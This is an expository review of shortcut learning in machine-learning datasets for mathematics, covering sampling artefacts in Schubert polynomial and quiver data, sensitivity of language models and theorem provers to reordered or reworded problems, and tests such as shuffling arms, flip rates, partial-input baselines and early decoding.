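Traces of the generator can also be much harder to see than a formula's length. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (Chau, Jenne and colleagues, 2025) presents nine datasets on research-level questions, one of which concerns products of Schubert polynomials. The product of two Schubert polynomials is a sum of Schubert polynomials, each multiplied by a whole number called a structure constant. The task is to predict this constant from three permutations, which identify the two factors and the term in the product.

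Most structure constants are zero, so Chau and colleagues needed a way to choose a balanced sample of zeros. They originally took three permutations with a nonzero constant and swapped two entries in one of them, which gave a constant of zero.

They then asked language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, to write short programs that predict the constant. Each model wrote 100 programs, and they kept the one with the best test score. Some of the selected programs were right on every test example, but inspection showed that the programs relied on how the examples were sampled rather than on a rule for structure constants.

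The trick depends on the length of a permutation, meaning its number of inversions. A constant can be nonzero only if the lengths of the two factors add up to the length of the third permutation, so the total of all three lengths is even. Swapping two entries always changes a permutation's length by an odd number, which makes the total odd. In one of the paper's examples, the permutations are 12354, 12354 and 12453. Their lengths are 1, 1 and 2, which total 4, and the constant is 1. Swapping the first two entries of the last permutation gives 21453, with length 3, and the total becomes 5. (Chau and colleagues print the condition the other way round, with odd totals for nonzero constants, but this example shows that even is correct.)

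The part of this rule that says an odd total means a constant of zero is a theorem, but the part that says an even total means a nonzero constant holds only because of how the sampler chose the problems. Neither the data nor the prompt mentioned the length of a permutation, and the prompt asked for the underlying combinatorial logic instead of shallow patterns. When the models had to answer directly, without writing a program, they were right only 50–60% of the time.

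The researchers could find this trace because they could read the programs. They would have had no such explanation from a trained network with the same score. Ordinary networks may also fail to use the cue, since it is hard for them to compute from one-line notation whether a permutation's length is odd or even. The cue is perfectly predictive but hard to extract, like Paren's long parity features. A reduced word makes the length easy to read, which may partly explain why Kvinge's networks did best on Schubert products in that notation.

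Chau and colleagues have since changed the sampler to apply a random number of swaps, drawn from a geometric distribution in which one swap is most likely, two the next most likely, and so on. The cue is now imperfect but still strong. An odd number of swaps is still more likely than an even one, so more than half of the zeros have an odd total. About half of the dataset consists of nonzero constants, all with even totals, so the same rule is still right more than 75% of the time.

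Two other datasets from Chau and colleagues raise similar problems. In the first, the task is to identify which grids of numbers, called Young tableaux, label the generators of a certain algebra. Chau and colleagues generated their own negative examples because a model had learned spurious correlations from the way an earlier team sampled them. In the second, the task is to decide whether a matrix is a weaving pattern, a kind of table that mathematicians use to count ways of sorting a list. They made the negative examples by altering genuine patterns, with extra constraints to make them harder to recognise, but they warn that a network may learn the sampling strategy instead. Small networks scored above 99% on the larger version of this task, compared with 85% for always answering "no", but these scores do not show whether the networks learned to recognise weaving patterns or only the sampling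 strategy.

### Search depth in quiver datasets

A program can also leave a trace by stopping a search early. A quiver is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no arrow from a node to itself and no two arrows in opposite directions between the same nodes. Mutation at a node changes the quiver in three steps:

1. For every path that goes into the node and out again, add an arrow from the start of the path to its end.
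2. Reverse every arrow that touches the node.
3. Cancel any pairs of opposite arrows.

For example, mutating 1 → 2 → 3 at node 2 adds an arrow from 1 to 3 and reverses the other two, which gives the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. Mutating at node 2 again restores the original quiver. All the quivers reachable from one another by mutations form a mutation class. A quiver's depth is the smallest number of mutations needed to reach it from a chosen starting quiver.

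Many mutation classes are infinite, so a program that generates quivers by mutation has to stop at some depth. Quivers found deeper in the search often have more arrows, because mutations can multiply them. In *Quiver Mutations, Seiberg Duality and Machine Learning*, Bao, Franco and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on quivers far from the start of the search, one of which had 765,262 arrows between two of its four nodes. If a program searches one class more deeply than another, a network could use the number of arrows to guess the class.

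Several datasets have unequal depths. Armstrong-Williams, Hirst and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Mutation-Acyclicity of Quivers*, trained networks to recognise four-node quivers that mutations can turn into a quiver without directed cycles. He, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, sorted quivers into six types using a graph network, which passes information along the arrows. The table compares their datasets with the quiver dataset of Chau and colleagues.

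| Dataset | Depth of search | Best reported network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong-Williams and colleagues, smaller set | 6 for both labels | 87.7% |
| Armstrong-Williams and colleagues, larger set | 7 for one label, 5 for the other | 87.6% |
| Chau and colleagues, seven classes | Two classes complete, others 8 to 10 | 92.9% |
| He and colleagues, six types | 8 for the largest type E quivers, others complete | 99.2% |

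No study seems to have tested directly whether networks use depth to recognise a class. Bao and colleagues tested a closely related question, whether classifiers work at new depths. Their simple statistical classifier predicted whether two quivers belonged to the same class. Its accuracy fell to about 50% at depths far from those in training, where it tended to classify pairs as unrelated. A neural network that also received a number for each node, taken from the physics of the problem, sorted deeper quivers into three classes with about 74% accuracy. It was almost always right at a depth between those it had trained on.

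Armstrong-Williams and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy whether or not the depths were equal. This suggests that depth was not the main cue, but the larger set also had many more starting quivers, so the comparison is not controlled. They avoided the problem in another dataset by including all 15,104 connected four-node quivers with at most two arrows between any two nodes. On this dataset, a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a surface, reached a Matthews correlation of 0.92, compared with about 0.75 for the networks on the larger set. Depth cannot explain this result, but the dataset contains every relabelling of only 667 different quivers, so a random split puts relabelled copies of most test quivers into the training data.

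Chau and colleagues found that telling type D from type E became somewhat harder when they searched type E more deeply, even though this gave the network more examples. This could be because the network had recognised type E quivers by their closeness to the start of the search, or because deeper quivers are more varied.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that He and colleagues designed for another purpose. They trained their network on quivers with up to 10 nodes, where only the largest type E quivers were cut off at depth 8, and then tested it on quivers with 12 to 20 nodes. Because large classes grow quickly, they cut off every type at depth 6 in the test set. The network classified 99.6% of the 12-node quivers correctly. If it had learned that quivers close to the start belong to type E, it would have mistaken many quivers of other types for type E. Accuracy fell to 89.1% at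 20 nodes, which He and colleagues attribute to the network having only four layers, too few to recognise the larger structures.

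## Do language models depend on the order and format of a mathematical problem?

Each network described so far learned one kind of problem from a dataset that researchers could search for cues. A large language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and outsiders rarely know what is in it. Researchers therefore reorder a problem or replace its names and numbers to see whether the model's accuracy changes.

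A drop in accuracy on rewritten problems may be due to chance, since a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. If it isn't, the drop shows that the model depends on how the problem is written, but not that it learned a cue correlated with the answer. The model may have memorised the original problem, or the new version may be harder to read or ambiguous. To show a shortcut, researchers have to identify the cue and change the answer by changing the cue, as Pfungst did when he stayed bent forward and the horse Hans kept tapping.

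### Reordered premises

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models on puzzles adapted from Zhang and colleagues' SimpleLogic. Every query was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the model wrote out a valid proof. A model therefore could not succeed by relying on cues such as the number of rules, which can suggest whether a query is provable but not how to prove it.

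Chen and colleagues presented the same rules in several orders. The forward order follows the proof, so "if A then B" comes before "if B then C". They scored the other orders by their agreement with the forward order, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly reversed). The table shows accuracy on 200 puzzles whose proofs each need 12 rules.

| Model | 1 (forward) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 (reversed) |
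|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These drops are too large to be chance, and memorisation cannot explain them because a program generated the puzzles from invented words such as "wozz". The errors suggest that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed and often invented the missing fact when the next rule did not apply yet. Invented facts invalidated 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs in forward order and 30% in reversed order.

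Using statements in the order given works well on texts that present steps in the order they are needed. If the models learned this habit from such texts, it is a shortcut. Chen and colleagues mention the training text and the models' design as possible causes but tested neither. They also note that people prefer premises in the forward order, though order affects people much less than models.

Their second test used 220 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics questions. They reordered the sentences in each problem, leaving the last in place, and made small edits for grammar. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, and they could use that order if it preserved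 the answer.

Some of the reordered problems are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The detail that he lost 10 bills on the way home comes only after all of this. The correct answer is 240, but a model that subtracted the lost bills last got 290. All four models solved the original and failed on this version, and a hurried human reader might make the same mistake.

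Part of the difficulty may come from the architecture. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token's representation can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. When such a model processes the sentence about spending half of the bills, it has no access to the later mention of the lost bills. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified decoder-only transformer cannot restore a scrambled list to its original order, however many layers it has, even when the input describes the scrambling. At least one item would have to move to an earlier position, which cannot draw on later ones. Two layers are enough if every token can draw on every other, or if blank scratch tokens follow the list.

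Alur and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason why language models benefit from writing intermediate steps, which also come after the whole problem. Reasoning models, which write many such steps before they answer, might then depend less on order. But the theorem leaves out several parts of a real transformer and does not cover training. Chen and colleagues' models wrote out their proofs step by step and still depended on order, so writing intermediate steps does not by itself remove the dependence.

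### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same reasoning steps. It tested 25 models. A separate test added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
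|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Their results for new names and numbers support this only weakly. The scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did not drop meaningfully even in 2024. The largest reported drop, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, is doubtful because the table lists the same score on the new versions for a different model, Gemma-7b-it.

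Mirzadeh and colleagues also point to the variation in scores across the 50 sets of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini scored around 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. This spread is no larger than chance would produce, since a model with an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The variation does show that the model could solve some questions with certain names and numbers but not with others.

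The 100 original questions are also only a sample. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) argued that a significance test must therefore allow for uncertainty in the original score as well as in the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues prefer their own test, but acknowledge that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and after controlling for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the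 computer, so the drop probably came from calculation errors.

Długosz and colleagues could explain the drop in two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, only by patterns learned from the training data. The drop disappeared when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt. These patterns could be cues or memorised questions from GSM8K, which is public. The other 12 models may have drops too small to detect in a comparison with 100 original questions. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent.

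The way numbers are written still affected larger models in 2025. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their digit count was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three.

### Irrelevant clauses

In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' altered questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

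This is the clearest candidate for a shortcut in these tests. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed to solve it, so a model can do well by using them all, but the added clause contains a number that isn't needed. However, a reader might also reasonably assume that the question would not mention the small kiwis unless they mattered.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this second explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published their altered questions, Opus wrote new clauses for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. With the unfiltered clauses, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reproduced the large drops reported in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed, the drop was between 0 and 2 points for all three models, statistically indistinguishable from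 zero.

The effect therefore disappeared when the clauses were clearly irrelevant. This was due to the choice of clauses rather than to better models, since the same version of GPT-4o was already available in 2024.

However, the filter may have removed fair questions along with ambiguous ones. One rejected clause said that the same bags used to contain 8 kilograms each "last season", which most people would ignore when asked about the current bags. A clause that misleads language models may also mislead the model that checks for ambiguity. A second model classified 36% of the clauses as irrelevant, compared with 12% for the first, but the drops on the questions it selected were still indistinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, the test could also miss a drop of a few points.

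### Can a model keep track of order and still give the same answer?

In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) studied 16 language models with about 1 to 8 billion weights and found evidence that a model's answers can stay the same when the premises are reordered, even if its internal representations change.

Each problem lists values of functions, such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and asks for the result of a chain, such as G(F(3)). The model has to find F(3) = 7 and then G(7) = −2, and ignore the distractor chain that starts from 5. Shuffling the listed values doesn't change the answer. Tao used problems with two or three steps and with four or seven distractor chains. For each of three combinations of these settings, Tao generated 100 problems and wrote each in the same 50 orders, which gave 5,000 prompts per model.

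Tao then recorded each model's internal representation of every prompt before it began to answer. This is a long list of numbers, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. The centre of an order is the average representation of the 100 problems written in that order. Tao's measure, the permutation signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), compares two kinds of variation:

SNR = (mean squared distance from the orders' centres to the overall centre) / (mean squared distance from each representation to its own order's centre)

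Suppose a representation is a single number, and two problems have the values 1 and 3 in one order and 5 and 7 in another. The centres of the two orders are 2 and 6, and the overall centre is 4. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 1, so the SNR is 4. If each problem had the same value in both orders, the two centres would be equal and the SNR would be 0.

Tao averaged this ratio over all the layers of each model and compared the models' SNR with their accuracy. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if both measures put the models in the same order.

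| Steps | Distractor chains | Correlation | Correlation adjusted for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly. Size explains part of this, because larger models tend to have both higher accuracy and a higher SNR. After adjusting for size, the correlation for three-step problems is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078). The 16 models are also not fully independent, since seven belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

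Invariance to order applies only to a model's output, so an invariant model can still represent order internally. For example, a program that finds the largest of three integers by going through the list can record each integer's position and still give the same answer for all six orderings. In Tao's task, a model has to find particular lines, so recording their positions could be useful. Finding information about order inside a network is therefore not evidence that its answers depend on order.

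The study does not show that the models use this information. Tao notes that the measure may reflect only superficial differences in position. The SNR also rises if a model represents different problems more similarly, even if its representations of different orders are no further apart. Average accuracy does not measure consistency either. On a set of 100 problems, a model with 60% accuracy could solve the same 60 in every order or a different 60 each time.

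### Theorem provers and equivalent statements

A theorem prover has to produce a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A cue cannot get an invalid proof accepted, but it can influence which proof the prover tries.

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 488 problems of miniF2F, a standard test for theorem provers. They made 5 to 15 versions of each problem and used Lean to certify that every version was equivalent to the original. The rewrites include reordered arguments, simple algebraic changes and alternative notation. The table shows the share of problems that each of three provers solved within eight attempts, when all eight were on the original or all eight were on the same randomly chosen rewrite.

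| Prover | Validation: original | Validation: rewritten | Test: original | Test: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |

All three provers did worse on the rewrites, by two to seven times the standard deviation across random choices of rewrite. The drops were larger on the validation problems, which developers use to compare versions of a model. Olejniczak and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depends on forms of statement it was exposed to during development. Familiarity with the original wording therefore probably explains part of the drop.

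Results on individual problems changed much more than the averages, in both directions. For some problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but proved a rewritten version in all 16 attempts. The averages also combine all types of rewrite, so they do not show the effect of reordering alone. The main experiments cover only provers that write a proof directly, without a long chain of reasoning first.

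More extensive rewording can make a theorem harder to prove as well as less familiar. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts reformulate 30 theorems for 14 provers and general language models. One original statement describes all the weighted averages of three points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The new version uses the smallest convex set that contains the points. The two sets are the same, but a prover has to recall or prove this fact to use it.

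Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six theorems only in their original form and none only in the new form. If both forms were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. GPT-5.4, the most recent general model from OpenAI in the comparison, solved two theorems only in the original form and one only in the new form, which is no evidence of a difference. Eleven of the 14 systems solved more theorems in the original form than in the new form, and the other three solved equal numbers in each. But all the systems were tested on the same 30 theorems, and six systems each solved four only in the original form and two only in the new form, so a few theorems may account for most of the pattern.

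## Which tests reveal a shortcut?

To expose a shortcut, researchers have to change something that an ordinary test set keeps fixed. They can rewrite the inputs, hide part of them, or read out what a network has computed before it answers. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### The shuffling test in three arms

A full shuffling test compares three accuracies. Investigators divide the objects into a training set and a test set, so that no object appears in both, even in a different order. They train one network on the original inputs and another of the same design on randomly shuffled inputs.

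| Arm | Training inputs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | Original |
| Transfer | Original | Shuffled |
| Retrained | Shuffled | Shuffled |

The baseline and transfer arms use the same trained network and the same test objects, so only the order can cause a gap in accuracy between them. If accuracy is lower in the transfer arm, the network depends on the order. If accuracy is the same in both arms, it does not depend on the order, although it may depend on some other cue.

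The transfer and retrained networks are tested on the same shuffled inputs, but the transfer network was trained on ordered data and the retrained network on shuffled data. If the retrained network does much better, the shuffled inputs contain enough information for a network of this design to learn from, and the transfer network's errors come from training on ordered data. If both do badly, the shuffled problem may be too hard for this design and this number of examples.

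The gap between the baseline and retrained arms measures how much the original order helps a network of this design, whether by supplying a cue or by making the problem easier to learn.

In the three-integer task, the test could turn out in any of these ways:

| What the networks learn | Baseline | Transfer | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum, from either kind of list | 100% | 100% | 100% |
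| The last entry from ascending lists, the maximum from shuffled ones | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| The last entry from ascending lists, a guess based on one entry from shuffled ones | 100% | 33% | 42% |

A rule that reads only one entry of a shuffled list can score at most 42%, by reporting the entry if it is 6 or more and answering 10 otherwise. A score of about 42% is therefore no evidence that a retrained network compares entries.

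Aslan and colleagues compared the baseline and retrained arms on the Calabi–Yau matrices, while the study of polytopes with 26 vertices compared the baseline and transfer arms. Each left open a question that including the missing arm could have resolved.

Retraining can also help show whether an alteration destroyed information. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that receive a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others without further training. Replacing every value by its rank within its column lowered the accuracy of two such models by 8.0 and 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary network refitted to the altered tables lost substantially less, so the tables still contained the information. Another alteration, which changed the relative weight of the directions in which the data vary most and least,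 lowered the accuracy of one of these models by 8.3 points. The refitted network lost at least as much, which suggests that the altered tables were harder for any model.

### Counting changed predictions

Accuracy can hide a dependence on order, because the new errors and new successes that reordering produces can cancel out. The flip rate avoids this by counting the share of inputs for which the network gives at least two different answers within an orbit, the set of rewritings of the same object.

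Suppose a network follows the last-entry rule, and an investigator writes four sets of integers in two random orders each.

| Integers | One order | Answer | Another order | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | (2, 5, 9) | 9, right | (9, 2, 5) | 5, wrong |
| 1, 4, 7 | (4, 1, 7) | 7, right | (7, 4, 1) | 1, wrong |
| 3, 6, 8 | (8, 3, 6) | 6, wrong | (3, 6, 8) | 8, right |
| 2, 3, 10 | (10, 2, 3) | 3, wrong | (2, 3, 10) | 10, right |

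Accuracy is 50% both times, but all four predictions change, so the flip rate is 100%.

The same thing happens in real networks on a smaller scale. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the sequence of image vectors given to a small vision-language model, then asked it yes-or-no questions. On 64 questions, it scored 78.1% with and without shuffling, but two answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. On 192 other questions, three random shuffles changed 27 of 576 answers (4.69%), 14 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy by 0.17 points on average.

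For yes-or-no questions, the relation is simple:

change in number correct = gains − losses

number of flips = gains + losses

With more than two possible answers, a prediction can also flip from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

An investigator can measure the flip rate without knowing the correct answers, so it is practical when those answers take a lot of computation to find. Models that choose their answers partly at random need a control, because their answers can change even when the input stays the same.

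In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) rotated the options in multiple-choice questions so that each one appeared once in every position. They derived two limits that connect flips to accuracy.

The accuracies under any two of the orders differ by at most the flip rate, because a question that never flips is either right in both or wrong in both. Accuracy is therefore the same under every order if no question flips, but it can also be the same when many do.

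Accuracy also limits the flip rate, because two different answers to a question cannot both be right. Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer, so with K orders and average accuracy A, the flip rate is at most K(1 − A). At 95% accuracy over four orders, at most 20% of the questions can flip.

A flipped answer does not by itself show that a network has learned a cue. Across 41 versions of language models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flip rates fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options were nearly tied. When a model is that unsure, any small disturbance may change its answer.

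A low flip rate isn't evidence that answers are correct either. The rule "always answer 10" never flips, but it is right on 30% of the lists. When Ok and colleagues combined a model's answers from an order and its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

### Predicting the target from the cue alone

A cue-only baseline shows how much a suspected cue could contribute. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure for inputs with several parts:

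1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

For mathematical data, the part of the input that a baseline keeps can be a single number, such as the row count that Erbin and Finotello used to predict Hodge numbers or the token count that revealed the size of a temperature. It can also be the entry at one position. On the ascending lists of three integers, a model that sees only the last entry can score 100%, while one that sees only the first or only the middle entry can score 30%, no better than always answering 10. Unlike the shuffling test, these baselines show which position carries the cue.

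Another test is to delete information that the task needs. In *HOLSTEP*, Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017) collected about 2.2 million statements from some 11,400 computer-checked proofs. Half were useful in the finished proof, and the other half came up along the way but were unnecessary. The task is to predict whether a statement is useful for proving a given conjecture, so guessing is right half of the time. Kaliszyk and colleagues trained each type of model with and without the conjecture. The table gives the better result from two ways of encoding the text.

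| Model | Statement only | Statement and conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71% | 71% |
| Convolutional network | 83% | 82% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 83% | 83% |

The models did no better when they were given the statement being proved. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns of characters or tokens, without any logical reasoning.

The dataset contains at least one simple cue, which is length. Useful statements average 95 tokens and the others 77. These averages don't show how much length contributes to the 71%, but testing a classifier given only the length would.

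In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) turned each HolStep formula into a graph and reached 90.3% accuracy with the conjecture and 90.0% without it. Their graphs give all variables the same label, so the network cannot be relying on variable names. They also put the maximum accuracy of a classifier that sees only the statement at 97%. Such a classifier has to make mistakes only where the same statement is useful for one conjecture and useless for another, which is rare in this dataset. Even a score of 97% on HolStep would therefore not show that a network relates statements to the conjecture.

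Some of this predictability may reflect real mathematics, since certain statements are useful for many conjectures. Relying on it is still a shortcut if the network is meant to judge whether a statement is useful for a particular conjecture.

### Word problems without the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, deleted the question from school arithmetic problems. In one of their examples, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. The story alone doesn't determine the answer, which is 5 if the question asks how many pens Jack has now and 8 if it asks about Mary.

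They tested networks on two standard collections, MAWPS and ASDiv-A. The table shows the results for the best network, called Graph2Tree.

| Test | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Complete problems | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Question removed | 77.7% | 64.4% |
| Always using the most common type of equation | 17.7% | 21.2% |

Unlike in a cue-only baseline, they trained the networks on complete problems and removed the questions only from the test set. This training did not specifically encourage the networks to do without the question, so the result is better evidence of what they had learned from ordinary training. But the networks had never seen a problem without a question, and a network trained on such problems might have scored even higher.

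When the question was restored, Graph2Tree solved 71% of the MAWPS problems and 63% of the ASDiv-A problems that it had got wrong without it. The high scores therefore do not mean that the networks ignored the question. For the problems that Graph2Tree solved either way, this test cannot show whether it used the question.

To find out, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP, a collection of 1,000 variations on 100 of the old problems. Some keep the story but change the question. Others change the story, add irrelevant information or reorder the phrases. Graph2Tree scored 43.8% on SVAMP after training on both older collections. Leaving out the 462 problems with a changed question raised its score by 13.7 points, which implies that it solved only about 28% of them. Many of its errors were therefore on problems where an answer based on the familiar story would be wrong.

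These were small networks from before the current generation of language models, but the same kind of test can also raise doubts about larger ones. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that large language models can score well on multiple-choice tests with the questions removed, after seeing only a few examples. Artefacts are not the only possible explanation, as the title suggests, because a capable model might infer the question from the options.

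### Does the network use the cue?

A high cue-only score shows that a cue is available in the data, but a network that sees the whole input may have learned a better method instead of using the cue.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on language inference, where a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A network that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, far above chance. A network that saw both sentences was right 91% of the time.

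They then edited premises so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is walking an ox in a green field in the original premise and sitting on it in the Sahara in the edited one. A network that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one version wrong.

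The network with access to both sentences was right on about 73% of the 300 edited examples from this dataset, although the edits targeted examples that a simple model could already solve. It had clearly learned to use the premise, but it scored only 42% on edits that changed the answer from "neither" to "implies". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong cue-only baseline suggests a network might be ignoring the rest of the input but does not prove it.

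A low cue-only score is also inconclusive. Feng and colleagues show this by hiding the answer in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. With A in the premise, the answer is "implies" if the hypothesis contains B, "contradicts" if it contains F and "neither" if it contains D. They arranged the other code words in the same way, so that each one occurs equally often with all three answers. A model that sees only one sentence can therefore do no better than chance, even though a model that sees both can score 100% by using the code words, without understanding either sentence.

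A milder case appeared in real data, where adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although the extra word would be useless to a person. In mathematics, the parity cue in the original Schubert polynomial dataset worked like the code words. It depended on the total length of three permutations, so a baseline given only one permutation could easily have missed it.

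### Which parts of the input matter?

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. For an image, the scores are usually displayed as a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed from such heatmaps that their classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of the image.

Patel and colleagues used attention weights to explain a simplified network that had no information about word order. It still solved 51.2% of the ASDiv-A problems. In one of them, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The network put all its attention on the word "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the researchers changed the problem so that John delivered 24 letters in all and the question asked for the number of houses, the network still attended to "every" and multiplied 3 by 24.

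The changed problem makes this explanation convincing. Patel and colleagues point out that attention is also easier to interpret in this network than in most, because each internal vector contains information about only one word. In ordinary networks, the vector for a word can also contain information about its neighbours. Feng and colleagues note that explanation methods usually approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and that the two can disagree in exactly the cases that matter.

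Using attribution on data from the original catalogue has a more basic problem. The maximum of three integers depends only on the largest entry, since small changes to the others have no effect. On an ascending list, a network that correctly computes the maximum should therefore get the same attribution map as one that reads the last entry. The maps differ only on lists in other orders, so an investigator who looks only at ascending lists could mistake the shortcut for a correct computation.

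### Decoding the answer before the last step

A network can also skip the procedure its designers intended. Checking the final answer cannot reveal this, because different procedures can give the same result. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, studied a network that learns to imitate insertion sort, an algorithm that takes numbers one at a time and places each among those already sorted. Training penalises errors in both the final order and the intermediate states, which the designers supply as hints.

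One test applied the network's final decoder, which turns its internal representation into an answer, to the representation after each earlier step. If the network followed insertion sort, the decoded list should not be fully sorted until the algorithm had finished.

Of 64 lists of 16 numbers, the network's output decoded as sorted for 5 at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. The reference algorithm took 14 steps to finish 5 of the lists and 15 steps to finish the other 59. The network also predicted the intermediate states poorly, and the part of the loss that measures those predictions hardly fell during training.

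This shortcut bypasses a procedure rather than exploiting a dataset artefact. The way the lists are written doesn't reveal their sorted order, and the network's answers can be entirely correct. Its only failure is that it doesn't sort the way its designers intended. They wanted it to learn the individual steps because it should then be able to repeat them on longer lists.

The network may have found a faster method. At each step it can pass information between every pair of numbers, so it could compute each number's final position by counting how many of the others are smaller. Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that decoding early does not show which procedure the network uses, because they applied the decoder at steps where the network does not normally use it.

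They also built a network that had to store its progress in six predefined states after every step. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. Its training included an extra signal that marked the end of each insertion, and without that signal it sorted none of the lists, even at length 16.

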